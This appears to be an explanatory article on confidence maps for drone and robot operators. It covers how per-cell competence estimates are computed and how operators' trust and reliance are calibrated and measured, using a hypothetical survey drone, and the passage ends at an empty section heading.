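# Maps of model confidence for human operators: how they are made, and whether operators calibrate their trust to them

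## What is a confidence map, and when is an operator's trust calibrated to it?

A confidence map uses colour to show how well an autonomous controller is expected to perform at each place. Operators of drones, ground robots and other uncrewed vehicles can consult one before a mission to decide which stretches to leave to the controller and which to handle themselves. Research on these maps draws on robotics and machine learning, where estimating a system's own competence goes by names such as proficiency self-assessment and machine self-confidence. It also draws on human factors, the study of how people work with machines, where researchers have long examined when operators trust automation and when they should. A confidence map works only if its colours match what the controller can do and the operator acts on them sensibly.

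### A survey drone on a ten-by-ten grid

Take a drone that photographs a piece of hill country. The survey area is a square of ten by ten cells, and the drone crosses each cell once, so the mission has 100 legs. On any leg the operator may fly by hand; otherwise the drone's controller flies. The controller is the software that turns sensor readings into steering and motor commands, here a neural network that engineers trained on recorded flights. Eighty cells are open pasture, where the controller completes 95% of its legs. The other twenty lie in a wooded ravine, where it completes 40%. The operator completes 80% of legs by hand in either terrain. A failed leg means unusable photographs, not a crash, so every leg counts the same. (The figures are hypothetical.)

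Flying alone, the controller completes an average of 84 legs, 76 over pasture and 8 in the ravine. An operator flying every leg by hand completes 80. If the controller flies the pasture legs and the operator flies the ravine legs, the expected total is 92. On this mission, good information about the controller can therefore raise the expected total from 84 to 92. An ordinary terrain map would not provide that information, because it doesn't show that this controller performs poorly in ravines but not, for example, in low sun over pasture.

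The controller's state space is the set of all situations it can be in, each a combination of position, height, speed, wind, light, battery charge and other variables. A flat map shows only position, so the colour of each cell has to summarise the other variables. Suppose that over pasture the controller completes 99% of legs in calm air and 79% in gusts, and that gusts blow one day in five. The cell then shows the average, 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 79% = 95%. On a gusty day that colour is misleading, because the true figure is 79%, just below the operator's own 80% (assuming wind does not affect her flying).

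A large state space also makes it impractical for experts to fill in the map by hand. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) contrasts its own automatic method with an earlier scheme by Hutchins and colleagues (2015), which needed experts to assign a confidence value in advance to every scenario the system might encounter. Even the small grid above has 6,000 scenarios when combined with five wind strengths, four kinds of light and three battery levels. Most methods therefore compute the values from simulated runs or a learned estimate.

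One colour on a confidence map can represent two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more data could reduce it. If the controller has succeeded on two of five flights through a ravine cell, the best estimate of its success rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 77%. After 200 successes in 500 flights, the range narrows to roughly 36% to 44%. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world or the sensors, and more data would not remove it. Engineers may know the success rate precisely and still be unable to predict whether the next gust will push the drone off course. The distinction matters to mission planners because too little data is a reason to run test flights first, while gusts are a reason to choose another route or a human pilot.

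A world-belief map looks much like a confidence map, but it shows what the system believes about the world, not how competent the system is. Suppose the same drone is searching for a lost hiker. The world-belief map might give one ravine cell a 30% chance of holding the hiker, the highest value on the grid, because the hiker's phone last connected near there. On the confidence map, the same cell has a value of 40%, among the lowest on the grid. If brighter cells mean higher values, an operator who mistook the world-belief map for a confidence map would see the ravine as the brightest cell and leave the controller in charge in one of the places where a human most needed to take over.

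Model calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed success, so about 80% of the cases marked 80% succeed. On the grid, that means about 76 successes in the eighty pasture cells and about 8 in the twenty ravine cells. Calibration alone doesn't make a map useful. A map that put 84% on all 100 cells would also be calibrated, since the controller completes 84 legs in 100, but it wouldn't help the operator choose which legs to hand over. Comparing 84% with her own 80%, she would sensibly hand over the whole mission and finish with 84 completed legs instead of 92.

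### Trust and reliance

Trust calibration concerns the operator rather than the model. Her trust is calibrated when it matches the system's competence in the situation at hand. Much of the idea's present form comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that aimed to make sense of conflicting findings. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is exposed to the consequences. Reliance is what she then does, such as leaving the system in control. They link trust to reliance through a sequence borrowed from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. Circumstances often prevent this, as when an operator trusts an autopilot but lacks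 the time to engage it, or finds that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Her workload and her confidence in her own skill also affect the decision.

Relying on automation too much is usually called misuse, and relying on it too little is called disuse, after Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse can show up as a failure to monitor the automation. They find that disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, and a confidence map would raise a false alarm if it colored cells red where the model was reliable. They use a third term, abuse, for designers and managers automating a function without regard for the effects on human performance.

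Lee and See give cases of both too much and too little trust. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. By contrast, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit of automation.

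Lee and See argue that appropriate reliance depends partly on how well trust matches what the automation can do, and they describe this match with three properties. Calibration is the correspondence between the level of trust and the level of capability. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a drone's competence drops by 55 percentage points as it passes from pasture into ravine, and the operator's trust falls only from 6 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale, her trust has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the system, such as flying rather than photographing, or to a particular moment. A confidence map is meant mainly to improve resolution and specificity. A single figure for the whole drone could, at best, get the average level of trust right.

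Researchers have since introduced more terms. A systematic review by Mehrotra et al. (2024) covers appropriate, warranted and justified trust, as well as trust calibration and appropriate reliance. For an operator with a map, the most important distinction is between trust and reliance, as the examples of four hypothetical operators on the survey mission show.

| Operator | Reported trust (1–7) | Pasture legs left to controller | Ravine legs left to controller | Expected successes |
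|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 80 | 20 | 84 |
| B | 6 | 70 | 10 | 86.5 |
| C | 3 | 80 | 0 | 92 |
| D | 3 | 40 | 0 | 86 |

Operator A trusts the drone and never intervenes, which is misuse in the ravine. Operator B trusts it just as much but flies 20 legs by hand, which is the right number. She does this whenever she has a free moment, so half of those legs are over pasture, where the controller would have done better. Operator C dislikes the drone and says so on the questionnaire, but she follows a house rule to fly by hand wherever the map shows less than 80%, and nobody could do better with the information available. Operator D also dislikes the drone but has no rule, and he flies half the pasture himself, which is disuse. Both operators who report high trust get poor results, as does one of the two who report low trust, while the other gets the best result.

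### How researchers measure calibration

The simplest way to measure trust is a questionnaire that asks people how far they trust the system, or automation in general. It measures their attitude but can mislead about their behaviour. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) that used a complacency scale to measure people's general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers 18.7%, although high scorers might have been expected to monitor it badly.

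In their survey of how autonomous systems can influence user trust, *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, Israelsen and Ahmed (2018) point to a similar gap. In a study by Dzindolet and colleagues, feedback about a system's performance tended to raise users' reported trust without a corresponding change in their behaviour. Israelsen and Ahmed conclude that designers should calibrate behaviour, which they can observe, rather than trust, which they can't measure directly. That seems right as a test of whether a map works, but it would be a mistake to stop asking operators what they think. Operator C performs perfectly because of a rule, and her employer could learn only from the questionnaire what might happen when the rule lapses.

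Researchers who measure behaviour often count the share of correct delegation decisions. Reliance on an AI's advice is usually considered appropriate when a person accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. By that definition, operator C overrelies on about 4 of the 80 pasture legs that she left to the controller, because it fails on them. She underrelies on about 8 of the 20 ravine legs that she took, because the controller would have succeeded on them. She therefore scores about 88 out of 100, although she is the best possible operator and had no means of avoiding these errors.

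Scoring each delegation by the odds at the time, rather than by the outcome, fixes this. Operator C then gets 100, A and B get 80 each, and D gets 60. Yet D completes more legs than A, because the score counts every error equally. A wrong delegation in the ravine loses 0.4 of a leg on average, while a needless takeover over pasture loses only 0.15.

Another measure is how steeply reliance rises with competence. From ravine to pasture, the controller's success rate rises by 55 percentage points. Operator A's rate of delegation stays flat, B's rises from 50% to 87.5%, and C's rises from 0% to 100%. A flat line shows that the map is not guiding the operator. Lee and See draw ideal trust as a diagonal, on which each level of capability has a matching level of trust. For a yes-or-no choice of who flies, however, the ideal is a step, with the operator delegating every leg on which the controller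 beats her own 80% success rate and no others. An operator who instead delegated in proportion to the controller's competence, handing over 95% of pasture legs and 40% of ravine legs, would complete about 88 legs and leave half of the map's value unused. An experimenter therefore needs to know how well each participant performs without the machine, both to place the step and to tell a wise override from a foolish one.

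The most careful measure compares people with the best decision possible from the information they had. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, work it out for decisions in which a person forms her own judgement, sees an AI's recommendation and then chooses. They define the reliance level γ as the probability that she follows the AI in those cases where the two recommendations differ. (Where they agree, there is no telling which one she followed.) Performance then gets a scale with two fixed points:

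- The rational baseline, R₀, is the expected score of the better of two blanket policies, always following the AI or always following the human.
- The rational benchmark, R, is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the information in each case to choose between them.

The difference, Δ = R − R₀, is the most that combining human and machine can add. To find out why real people fall short, Guo and colleagues calculate one more quantity, Rᵐ: the score of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did but may pick the best occasions for it. With B as the real person's score, the shortfall splits into two parts:

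- reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ, the cost of following the AI too often or too seldom;
- discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ, the cost of following it on the wrong occasions.

The method also applies to the drone if each leg is treated as a choice between delegating to the controller and flying by hand. The baseline is 84 and the benchmark is 92, so Δ is 8. Operator A delegates every leg and has a reliance loss of 8/8 = 1, but no discrimination loss, because there is no choice of legs to get wrong. Operator D delegates only in the right terrain but too rarely, and has a reliance loss of 6/8 = 0.75. Operator B delegates exactly as often as she should, so her reliance loss is zero and her whole shortfall is a discrimination loss of 5.5/8, or about 0.69. A confidence map mainly helps operators like B, who delegate the right number of legs but not always the right ones.

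Some evidence suggests that B's problem is the common one. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered multiple-choice questions from the American law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations of the AI's answers did not help because people relied on the AI too much. Participants did follow the AI more than they should have, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people tell where the AI will succeed from where it will fail, and a confidence map gives that kind of information across terrain.

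They also reanalyzed a study by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, in which the AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark barely exceeded the baseline. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by consulting the humans, so the experiment could hardly have shown a human and an AI doing better together than the AI alone. A map study would have the same problem if its controller beat its participants everywhere.

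In a study by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting whether defendants would be rearrested, people with AI advice did better than unaided people when they stated a probability, but about the same when they answered yes or no. An operator might likewise estimate the drone's chances well and still choose poorly who should fly. All three experiments used text on a screen, and none used maps or trained operators. The lack of trained operators may matter, since Lee and See report that Riley found in 1996 that pilots, who are used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did.

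### From the estimate to the override

Scores like these measure how much a person lost, but not where the problem began. Norton, Admoni and colleagues, in *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, divide the process into four stages, each with its own measurements. The robot assesses its proficiency, it communicates the result, the human comes to understand it, and the robot picks up the human's intentions and reactions, which may start the cycle again. They define proficiency by the probability and extent of success within a time limit, across a range of environmental conditions and relative to a context-dependent standard. By that definition, "95%" is incomplete without a time limit for the leg, the weather conditions it covers, and the required sharpness of the photographs.

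One of their measures for the first stage is the accuracy-versus-rejection curve, which plots success on accepted tasks against the share of tasks refused. If the drone accepts every leg, it succeeds on 84%. If it refuses the 20 legs with the lowest confidence, it succeeds on 95% of the rest. There would be no such gain if the map's confidence values did not help predict success.

Norton and colleagues divide the human's understanding into perception (did she see the colour?), comprehension (does she know what it means?) and projection (can she use it to foresee what will happen?). Experimenters can test projection by freezing a simulation and asking what the vehicle will do next. They can also watch what people do and count their interventions, but the count doesn't measure whether those interventions are well placed. B and C each take over 20 legs, for example, but only C's takeovers are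 all well placed. Norton and colleagues caution that some of their metrics still lack robust validation, and that how metrics at different stages relate is still an open question.

An assessment of a model's competence can come before, during or after the task. A confidence map that the operator studies while planning is a pre-mission report, and the same map becomes a live display if its colours change as the wind picks up. Assessments made after the task help correct the next map. Before take-off, the operator has time to redraw the route or plan a handover, but in flight she may have only seconds to act. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment* (2022) concerns reports that operators received before a simple navigation task, so its results may not apply to live displays.

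The process of using a confidence map has five steps: estimate, map, reading, trust and override. Norton and colleagues list trust as one of several human factors that a robot might monitor, but it is a separate step here because an operator can understand a map and still not believe it. No published experiment appears to cover the whole process, from a trained operator studying a map of model confidence before a mission to that operator taking over.

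A break at any link defeats the map's purpose. If the estimate comes from a simulator without trees, the ravine may get the same 95% as the pasture, and a careful operator will hand every leg to the controller and complete 84. A sound estimate doesn't help if the colour scale shows 40% and 95% in the same shade of green. Misreading the map can be worse than having none. An operator who reverses the colours will fly the pasture by hand, leave the ravine to the controller, and complete 72 legs, fewer than either would complete alone. A run of luck can also weaken an operator's trust in the map. The controller will complete three ravine legs in a row about 6% of the time, and an operator who has just seen this may stop believing the 40%. Even an operator who reads the map correctly and believes it may be too busy with a second drone to take over when the first one reaches the trees.

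## How is an expected confidence computed for each place on the map?

Engineers can get a value for each cell from experts, records of earlier flights, the disagreement between several trained models, or simulated missions. Some of these methods give a chance of success, which the survey drone's operator can compare directly with her own 80%. Others give a score or a measure of how little the engineers know, and she would be wrong to read either as a percentage.

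### Expert judgement and flight records

Hutchins, Cummings, Draper and Hughes took the expert route in 2015. They represented a system's self-confidence through its competency boundaries, the limits of what it can handle, and proposed a display called a trust annunciator panel. (In a cockpit, an annunciator panel is a group of warning and status lights.)

For the survey drone, an expert could write rules instead of filling in all 6,000 scenarios by hand, for example starting at 95% and subtracting 55 points under trees and 20 in gusts. Such rules need no flight data, and they can cover a hazard the drone has never encountered, such as a new power line. But they may get combinations of conditions wrong. For the ravine on a gusty day, these rules give 20%, although the trees may shelter the drone from the wind and keep its success rate near 40%. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*,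 Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) urge caution about human judgement here because people's skill at inferring what other people can do doesn't carry over to machines, which succeed and fail in unfamiliar ways. Designers also can't know in advance which of their many assumptions will matter.

Engineers can compute a cell's expected confidence from flight records instead of relying on judgement. After each flight, they log which cells the controller completed, and a cell's value is the share of attempts that succeeded. Researchers at Oxford, including Churchill and colleagues (2015) and Gurău and colleagues (2018), have worked on place-based records of this kind.

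Most cells will have only a few flights at first, so engineers smooth the raw shares with data from elsewhere. If the controller has completed all three of its flights in a ravine cell, the raw share is 100%, which is hard to believe in a ravine where it usually completes 40%. Engineers can count the ravine's average as ten extra flights, four of them successful, which gives (3 + 4) / (3 + 10) = 54%. With enough flights, the cell's own record outweighs the borrowed data. If the cell is really a clearing and the controller completes 95 of 100 flights there, the same formula gives 99/110 = 90%.

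Borrowing from cells with different terrain distorts a cell's expected confidence. Suppose engineers average each cell with its eight neighbours. The average for a pasture cell beside a straight ravine edge then combines six pasture values with three ravine values, which gives (6 × 95% + 3 × 40%) / 9 = 77%. The operator sees a figure below her own 80% and takes over in a cell where the controller completes 95% of its legs. Engineers can avoid this by borrowing from cells with similar terrain rather than simply from the nearest cells.

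Flight records can also stop improving once operators start using the map. An operator who follows the map flies the ravine by hand, so the records gain no new controller flights there. Even if engineers improve the controller, the ravine stays red on the map until someone deliberately tests the controller there again.

### Disagreement between models

Where the controller has never flown, engineers can compare the predictions of several models. As Senanayake (2024), in *The Role of Predictive Uncertainty and Diversity in Embodied AI*, explains, estimating epistemic uncertainty involves representing many possible models, for instance as a set or as a probability distribution. One such set is an ensemble, a group of neural networks that engineers train separately for the same task. Where data are plentiful the networks tend to agree, and where data are scarce their predictions drift apart.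 An ensemble of five might give these chances of success for three cells of the survey area (the figures are again hypothetical):

| Cell | Predictions of the five networks | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasture | 94%, 95%, 95%, 96%, 95% | 95% | 0.6 points |
| Ravine | 39%, 40%, 41%, 40%, 40% | 40% | 0.6 points |
| Quarry, never flown | 95%, 60%, 88%, 35%, 72% | 70% | 21 points |

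The standard deviation measures disagreement among the networks, not competence. A map of the standard deviation alone would give the ravine and the pasture the same colour, because the networks agree equally closely about both. A map of the mean alone would show 70% in the quarry without showing that this estimate is little more than a guess. Agreement can also be misleading when all the networks lack the same information. If season is not among their inputs, all five will give pasture 95% whether or not it is covered in snow.

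A Gaussian process is a statistical model that provides a similar measure without an ensemble. It treats performance as a surface over the map on which nearby points tend to have similar values. Suppose engineers expect a 70% success rate everywhere, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and then measure 90% at one test site, with an error of about 5 points. If similarity fades over a distance of about two cells, the estimates come out as follows:

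- At the test site, 89% with a standard deviation of 5 points.
- Two cells away, 81% with a standard deviation of 16 points.
- Six cells away, 70% with a standard deviation of 20 points, as if there had been no test.

Once engineers have fixed the model's settings, the standard deviation depends on where they tested and how precise their measurements were, but not on the results. They can therefore use it to choose where to test next, but an operator can't use it to decide whether to hand over.

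Uncertainty about the terrain differs from uncertainty about the controller. Senanayake gives the example of a Mars rover that builds an elevation map but can't see behind a boulder. Flat ground or a two-metre pit is plausible there, but a pit ten kilometres deep is not, so the rover stores a mean and a variance for the elevation of each point. This world-belief map describes the ground, not how well the rover drives. To turn it into a confidence map, engineers would have to sample many possible terrains from it, run the controller over each, and count how often the rover gets across.

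### Simulating the mission

Engineers can treat a whole mission the same way by simulating it many times and scoring the results. They can use either a hand-built simulator or a learned world model, a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and the controller's action. Feeding each prediction back into the network produces a complete simulated run. Small errors accumulate over the run, so the model also has to forecast how uncertain its predictions become.

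In *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023) first trained an ensemble of networks on recorded runs to capture epistemic uncertainty. They then compared forecasts from randomly chosen members with the recorded outcomes, and trained another network to reproduce the remaining errors, which represent aleatoric uncertainty. They used two stages to avoid counting a lack of data twice, once as disagreement within the ensemble and again as randomness in the world.

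They tested the method on a simulated arm that pushes a ball and a simulated drone that has to reach a target in time. The drone carried a payload whose mass varied between runs and was hidden from the model. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted chance of success and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. Over 250 drone scenarios, the method scored 0.190 with ample training data and 0.245 with limited data. A common alternative, which assumes that randomness follows a bell curve, scored 0.712 and 0.782 respectively.

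That is a large improvement, but with limited data the drone forecasts were still barely better than answering 50% every time, which would score 0.25. The arm's scores were much better, at 0.072 and 0.061. The line between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on which measurements the model has. For example, weighing the hidden payload before take-off would remove that source of randomness.

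Engineers can use simulated missions to compute a confidence for each cell in two ways. They can start a batch of runs in every cell, which gives the chance of finishing the mission from there, or start every run at the launch site and count how often the controller crosses each cell successfully. If every route from an easy pasture cell leads through the ravine, that cell would be red on a map of finished missions and green on a map of crossings. The survey operator hands over control one leg at a time, so she needs the map of crossings. However, counting crossings produces little data about cells the controller avoids. If it enters a cell in 4% of 250 runs, the cell's colour is based on only ten runs.

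### From outcomes to a score

Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, or FaMSeC, is a framework for turning information about a controller into a report for people who don't know how the controller works. It covers systems that make a sequence of decisions under uncertainty, and it divides their self-confidence into five factors. For the survey drone, the factors would answer these questions:

- Alignment with the user's intent: has the software translated the operator's instructions into the right objective?
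- Model and data validity: do the simulated wind and terrain behave like the real ones?
- Solver quality: are the plans that the onboard computer finds good enough, given its limited time and power?
- Outcome assessment: how do the likely results compare with what the operator wants?
- Historical performance: how did similar missions turn out?

Israelsen and colleagues show in detail how to compute two of these factors, solver quality and outcome assessment. For solver quality, engineers train a model to predict how well a trusted but slower planner would do on a given task, and compare the onboard planner's performance with that prediction. According to *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, this work assumed that the user's intent and the model of the world were already ideal. An outcome score therefore can't show the operator that the simulator is wrong,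 for example that it leaves out the trees in a ravine.

Outcome assessment starts with a target, the worst result that the user would accept. The upper partial moment (UPM) is the average amount by which simulated runs beat the target, counting runs that miss it as zero. The lower partial moment (LPM) is the average amount by which runs fall short of the target, counting runs that beat it as zero.

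Suppose 80% of runs beat the target by 10 points and 20% miss it by 20. The calculation is then:

- UPM = 0.8 × 10 = 8
- LPM = 0.2 × 20 = 4
- UPM / LPM = 2

The ratio can be anything from zero to infinity, so Israelsen and colleagues take its logarithm and apply a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a fixed range. On a scale from 0 to 1, the result is 1 / (1 + e^(−ln 2)), which simplifies to UPM / (UPM + LPM) = 8/12 = 0.67. FaMSeC uses a scale from −1 to 1, on which the same mission scores (UPM − LPM) / (UPM + LPM) = 4/12 = 0.33. Neither figure is the chance of success, which is 80%.

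The logarithm is essential because the ratio can't be negative, and the logistic of a non-negative number is at least 0.5. Without the logarithm, a controller that missed the target in every run would still score 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1, or 0 on FaMSeC's scale, where 0 is supposed to mean that gains and losses balance.

A setting called α controls how heavily large margins count. The calculation raises each margin to the power α before averaging, and the mission above then gets the following scores:

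| α | UPM | LPM | Ratio | Score from 0 to 1 | Score from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 80 | 80 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

With α = 0, only the numbers of successes and failures matter, and the score from 0 to 1 is exactly the success rate. With α = 2, the few large failures weigh as much as the many modest successes. Israelsen and colleagues prefer α = 1 because average gains and losses are easy to understand, but they recommend α = 0 for tasks that simply succeed or fail. The survey legs are such a task, since the photographs are either usable or not. The choice also affects model calibration, because with α = 1 a cell marked 0.67 does not mean that 67% of legs will succeed, so it can't be checked against the observed success rate.

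Very different missions can have the same score. If half the runs beat the target by 20 points and half miss it by 10, the moments are 10 and 5, so the ratio is again 2 and the score is again 0.33, although this controller succeeds only half the time instead of 80%. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that a moderately positive score could mean likely small gains with rare large losses, or the reverse. They suggest trying other values of α, or separate thresholds for gains and losses. An operator for whom a large loss means a crashed aircraft would need to know which kind of mission the colour represents.

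Israelsen and colleagues argue against colouring the map by expected reward, the average total reward that the planner calculates for each state. This would be simpler, since a planner usually has the figure already, but an average hides how widely the results are spread. Engineers also adjust rewards until the system behaves well, and they can rescale them without changing its behaviour. A user would have to understand these adjustments to set a sensible target.

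The running example is a driverless truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. In one case the truck followed the best possible plan, but over 10,000 simulated runs the gang caught it slightly more often than it got through, and the score was negative. A low score may therefore mean that the task is hard, not that the planner is bad. The truck also received scores on three road networks, with 1,000 runs on each. It scored −1 where it had no way past the gang, and its score rose as the network offered more escape routes. A confidence map relies on this kind of variation in the same controller's scores from place to place.

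### A simulated aircraft in two winds

In *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025) applied outcome assessment to a small fixed-wing aircraft with a learned controller. They trained a world model on 40,000 one-minute simulated flights with random control inputs. The controller used this model to predict the effects of many possible action sequences, carried out the first action of the best sequence, and planned again. The aircraft's mission was to pass within 25 metres of as many of six targets as it could in 60 seconds.

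They simulated 25 missions in calm air and 25 in a wind of about 7 metres per second. The wind was constant throughout each mission, so the study does not show what happens when the weather changes in flight. They scored three results that an operator would care about (remaining battery, time to the first target, and number of targets visited) instead of total reward.

Results that come in steps, such as a count of targets, required their own version of the formula. Each result gets a rank, and a run that exactly meets the target counts as one step above it, so that it adds to the upper moment. Suppose the operator wants at least three targets, and 25 runs produce five with four targets, ten with three, five with two and five with one. The upper moment is (5 × 2 + 10 × 1) / 25 = 0.8 and the lower is (5 × 1 + 5 × 2) / 25 = 0.6. The score is (0.8 − 0.6) / (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.14, and the success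 rate is 60%.

The operator would see a word instead of the number. Scores above 0.5 become "very good", which means the upper moment is more than three times the lower. Scores below −0.5 become "very bad", and those near zero become "fair". Conlon and colleagues give these answers to questions that an operator might ask:

| Question | Calm air | Wind of 7 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Will at least 40% of the battery remain? | Very good | Very bad |
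| Will it reach the first target within 20 seconds? | Very good | Very good |
| Will it visit at least three targets? | Very good | Fair |
| Will it visit at least four targets? | Very bad | Very bad |

In calm air the aircraft almost always visited three targets. In the wind it averaged 2.5, but individual runs ranged from none to four. The average time to the first target was 17 seconds in calm air and 16 in the wind, but its standard deviation doubled from 4 to 8 seconds. A map based on time to the first target would therefore look equally good in both conditions, but a map based on battery charge would not. Designers have to choose which result the colour represents, or draw a separate map for each.

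The scores changed sensibly with wind, but the study does not establish that they are accurate, because Conlon and colleagues did not compare them with a separate set of missions. It is also unclear how much the scores depended on the learned world model, because the 25 missions come from a conventional flight simulator in the description of the experiment but from the learned model in the diagram of the method.

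Twenty-five runs are also too few for a precise estimate. If a controller's true success rate is 80%, the observed rate in 25 runs will usually fall between about 64% and 96%. About 250 runs would narrow the margin to 5 percentage points either way. A controller that fails one run in ten has a 7% chance of completing all 25, in which case the lower moment is zero and the score is a perfect 1.

Simulation takes nearly all of the computing time. On a laptop, each set of 25 runs took an average of 46.7 seconds to simulate and about 0.0005 seconds to analyse. Conlon and colleagues started every mission from the same position, so they produced a report rather than a map. At their speed, a map of 100 cells would take about 78 minutes for one set of conditions. Covering all 6,000 scenarios on the survey grid would take more than three days, and ten times as long with 250 runs per scenario. Conlon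 and colleagues point to work on reusing simulated runs, though nobody had yet applied it directly to aircraft. A slow calculation may be acceptable the week before a mission, but not for reassessment in flight, because a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop and wait for the result.

### Robots driven by large pretrained models

Some newer robots choose their actions with a large vision-language model, a pretrained network that takes camera images and written instructions. Experts would find it hard to draw competency boundaries for such a model, because its training covers far more than the robot's own task. An ensemble would require several versions of a very large network. Flight records and simulated missions remain practical, because they depend only on what the robot does. Senanayake points out that engineers often have to shrink a large model to fit the robot's onboard hardware, which introduces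 errors. A map should therefore be based on runs of the shrunken model.

*GroundControl* (Darabi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score based on how a robot moves. It assumes that the distance to the goal shrinks steadily on a good run. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, predicts the next distance. The score combines the gap between the predicted and actual distances with the robot's net progress, how often it gets closer, how direct its path is, and how often it reverses an action.

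They tested the score on 300 simulated navigation tasks with GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-1.5-Flash, none of which was among the strongest models by 2026. To judge the score, they ranked the runs by uncertainty and plotted a curve similar to Norton and colleagues' accuracy-versus-rejection curve, but with the failure rate in place of the success rate. With GPT-4o, the score's average error relative to a perfect ranking was 0.0024, compared with 0.28 for a random ranking and 0.19 for a measure of how varied the robot's actions were.

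The near-perfect result is less impressive than it looks, because the score includes something very close to the outcome it is meant to predict. Darabi and colleagues computed the scores after the runs had ended and gave a quarter of the weight to net progress, which compares the robot's final distance from the goal with its starting distance. A run counts as a success if the robot gets within one metre of the goal.

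GroundControl can't colour a map before a mission on its own, because it needs a run to score. Engineers could simulate runs from every cell and average the scores, but they would then also know which runs succeeded and could use the success rate instead. The score might still add information where the robot reaches its goal only after long detours, because a success rate counts those runs the same as direct ones.

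The comparison also suggests an uncertainty signal that works for one pretrained model may fail for another. On the longest tasks, ranking GPT-4o's runs by the variety of its actions was worse than ranking them at random. With GPT-5-mini, the same measure did almost as well as GroundControl on average across all tasks.

### From many dimensions to two

Conlon and colleagues' aircraft has 18 state variables, including speed, orientation, wind and battery charge, but a flat map has only two coordinates. Israelsen and colleagues distinguish broad statements of competence, which average over conditions, from statements that specify their conditions. An example of the first is that a drone can carry heavy packages in rough weather, and an example of the second is that it can fly five miles with a two-kilogram payload in winds under ten knots. The same distinction applies to maps.

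The 95% for the survey drone's pasture cells is an average over calm and gusty days. A designer can instead show the worst case, the lowest success rate in any wind. The choice can matter a great deal. Take two cells on another survey, where a failed leg means a crash:

| Wind | Share of days | Ridge cell | Plateau cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 50% | 98% | 92% |
| Westerly | 30% | 98% | 90% |
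| Northerly | 10% | 98% | 86% |
| Easterly | 10% | 20% | 86% |
| Average | | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| Worst case | | 20% | 86% |

A map of averages shows both cells in the same colour, so the operator has no warning that the drone crashes in the ridge cell four times out of five in an easterly wind. A worst-case map would show this danger.

A single rare condition can decide every colour on a worst-case map. If designers include a storm that blows one day in a thousand and leaves the controller a 5% chance of success anywhere, the whole map drops to 5% and no longer distinguishes between cells. A compromise is to average over the worst tenth of days, which gives about 20% for the ridge cell and 85% for the plateau cell even with the storm included.

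A weather forecast gives a better average than the yearly one because it uses what the operator already knows about the day of the mission. If there is a 60% chance of an easterly that day, the ridge cell's expected confidence falls to 0.4 × 98% + 0.6 × 20% = 51%.

Altitude and heading need different treatment from wind, because the mission plan sets them. Suppose the controller completes 95% of legs through a cell at 80 metres and 50% at 30 metres. If the plan calls for 80 metres, the map should show 95% rather than the average of 72.5%. Showing the worst case would be even more misleading, because it would warn the operator about an altitude the drone won't fly at. Similarly, if a low sun blinds the camera in only one direction, the map should show the value for the planned heading. Before anyone has chosen a route, the designer could show the best value for each cell and the altitude or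 heading that achieves it.

Projection also hides that neighbouring cells share the same weather. Suppose the drone has to cross ten ridge cells in a row, each with an average of 90.2%. Multiplying the averages gives a 36% chance of crossing all ten. But on nine days out of ten the drone has a 98% chance in each cell, and so an 82% chance of crossing them all. On the tenth day, when the wind is easterly, it has almost no chance. The true figure is therefore about 74%, and easterly winds account for more than a third of the failures. Software that plans routes needs the separate values for each wind, even if the operator's screen shows only one colour per cell.

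## How can the map be checked before the mission, and what makes it go out of date?

Engineers check a confidence map by flying the controller on test legs and comparing the results with the map's colours. The flights must be new, because a map will nearly always agree with the records used to make it. New runs in the same simulator can't replace these flights, because they repeat the simulator's mistakes, such as missing trees. Test flights check only the map's estimate, not how an operator reads or uses the map.

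### Reliability and discrimination

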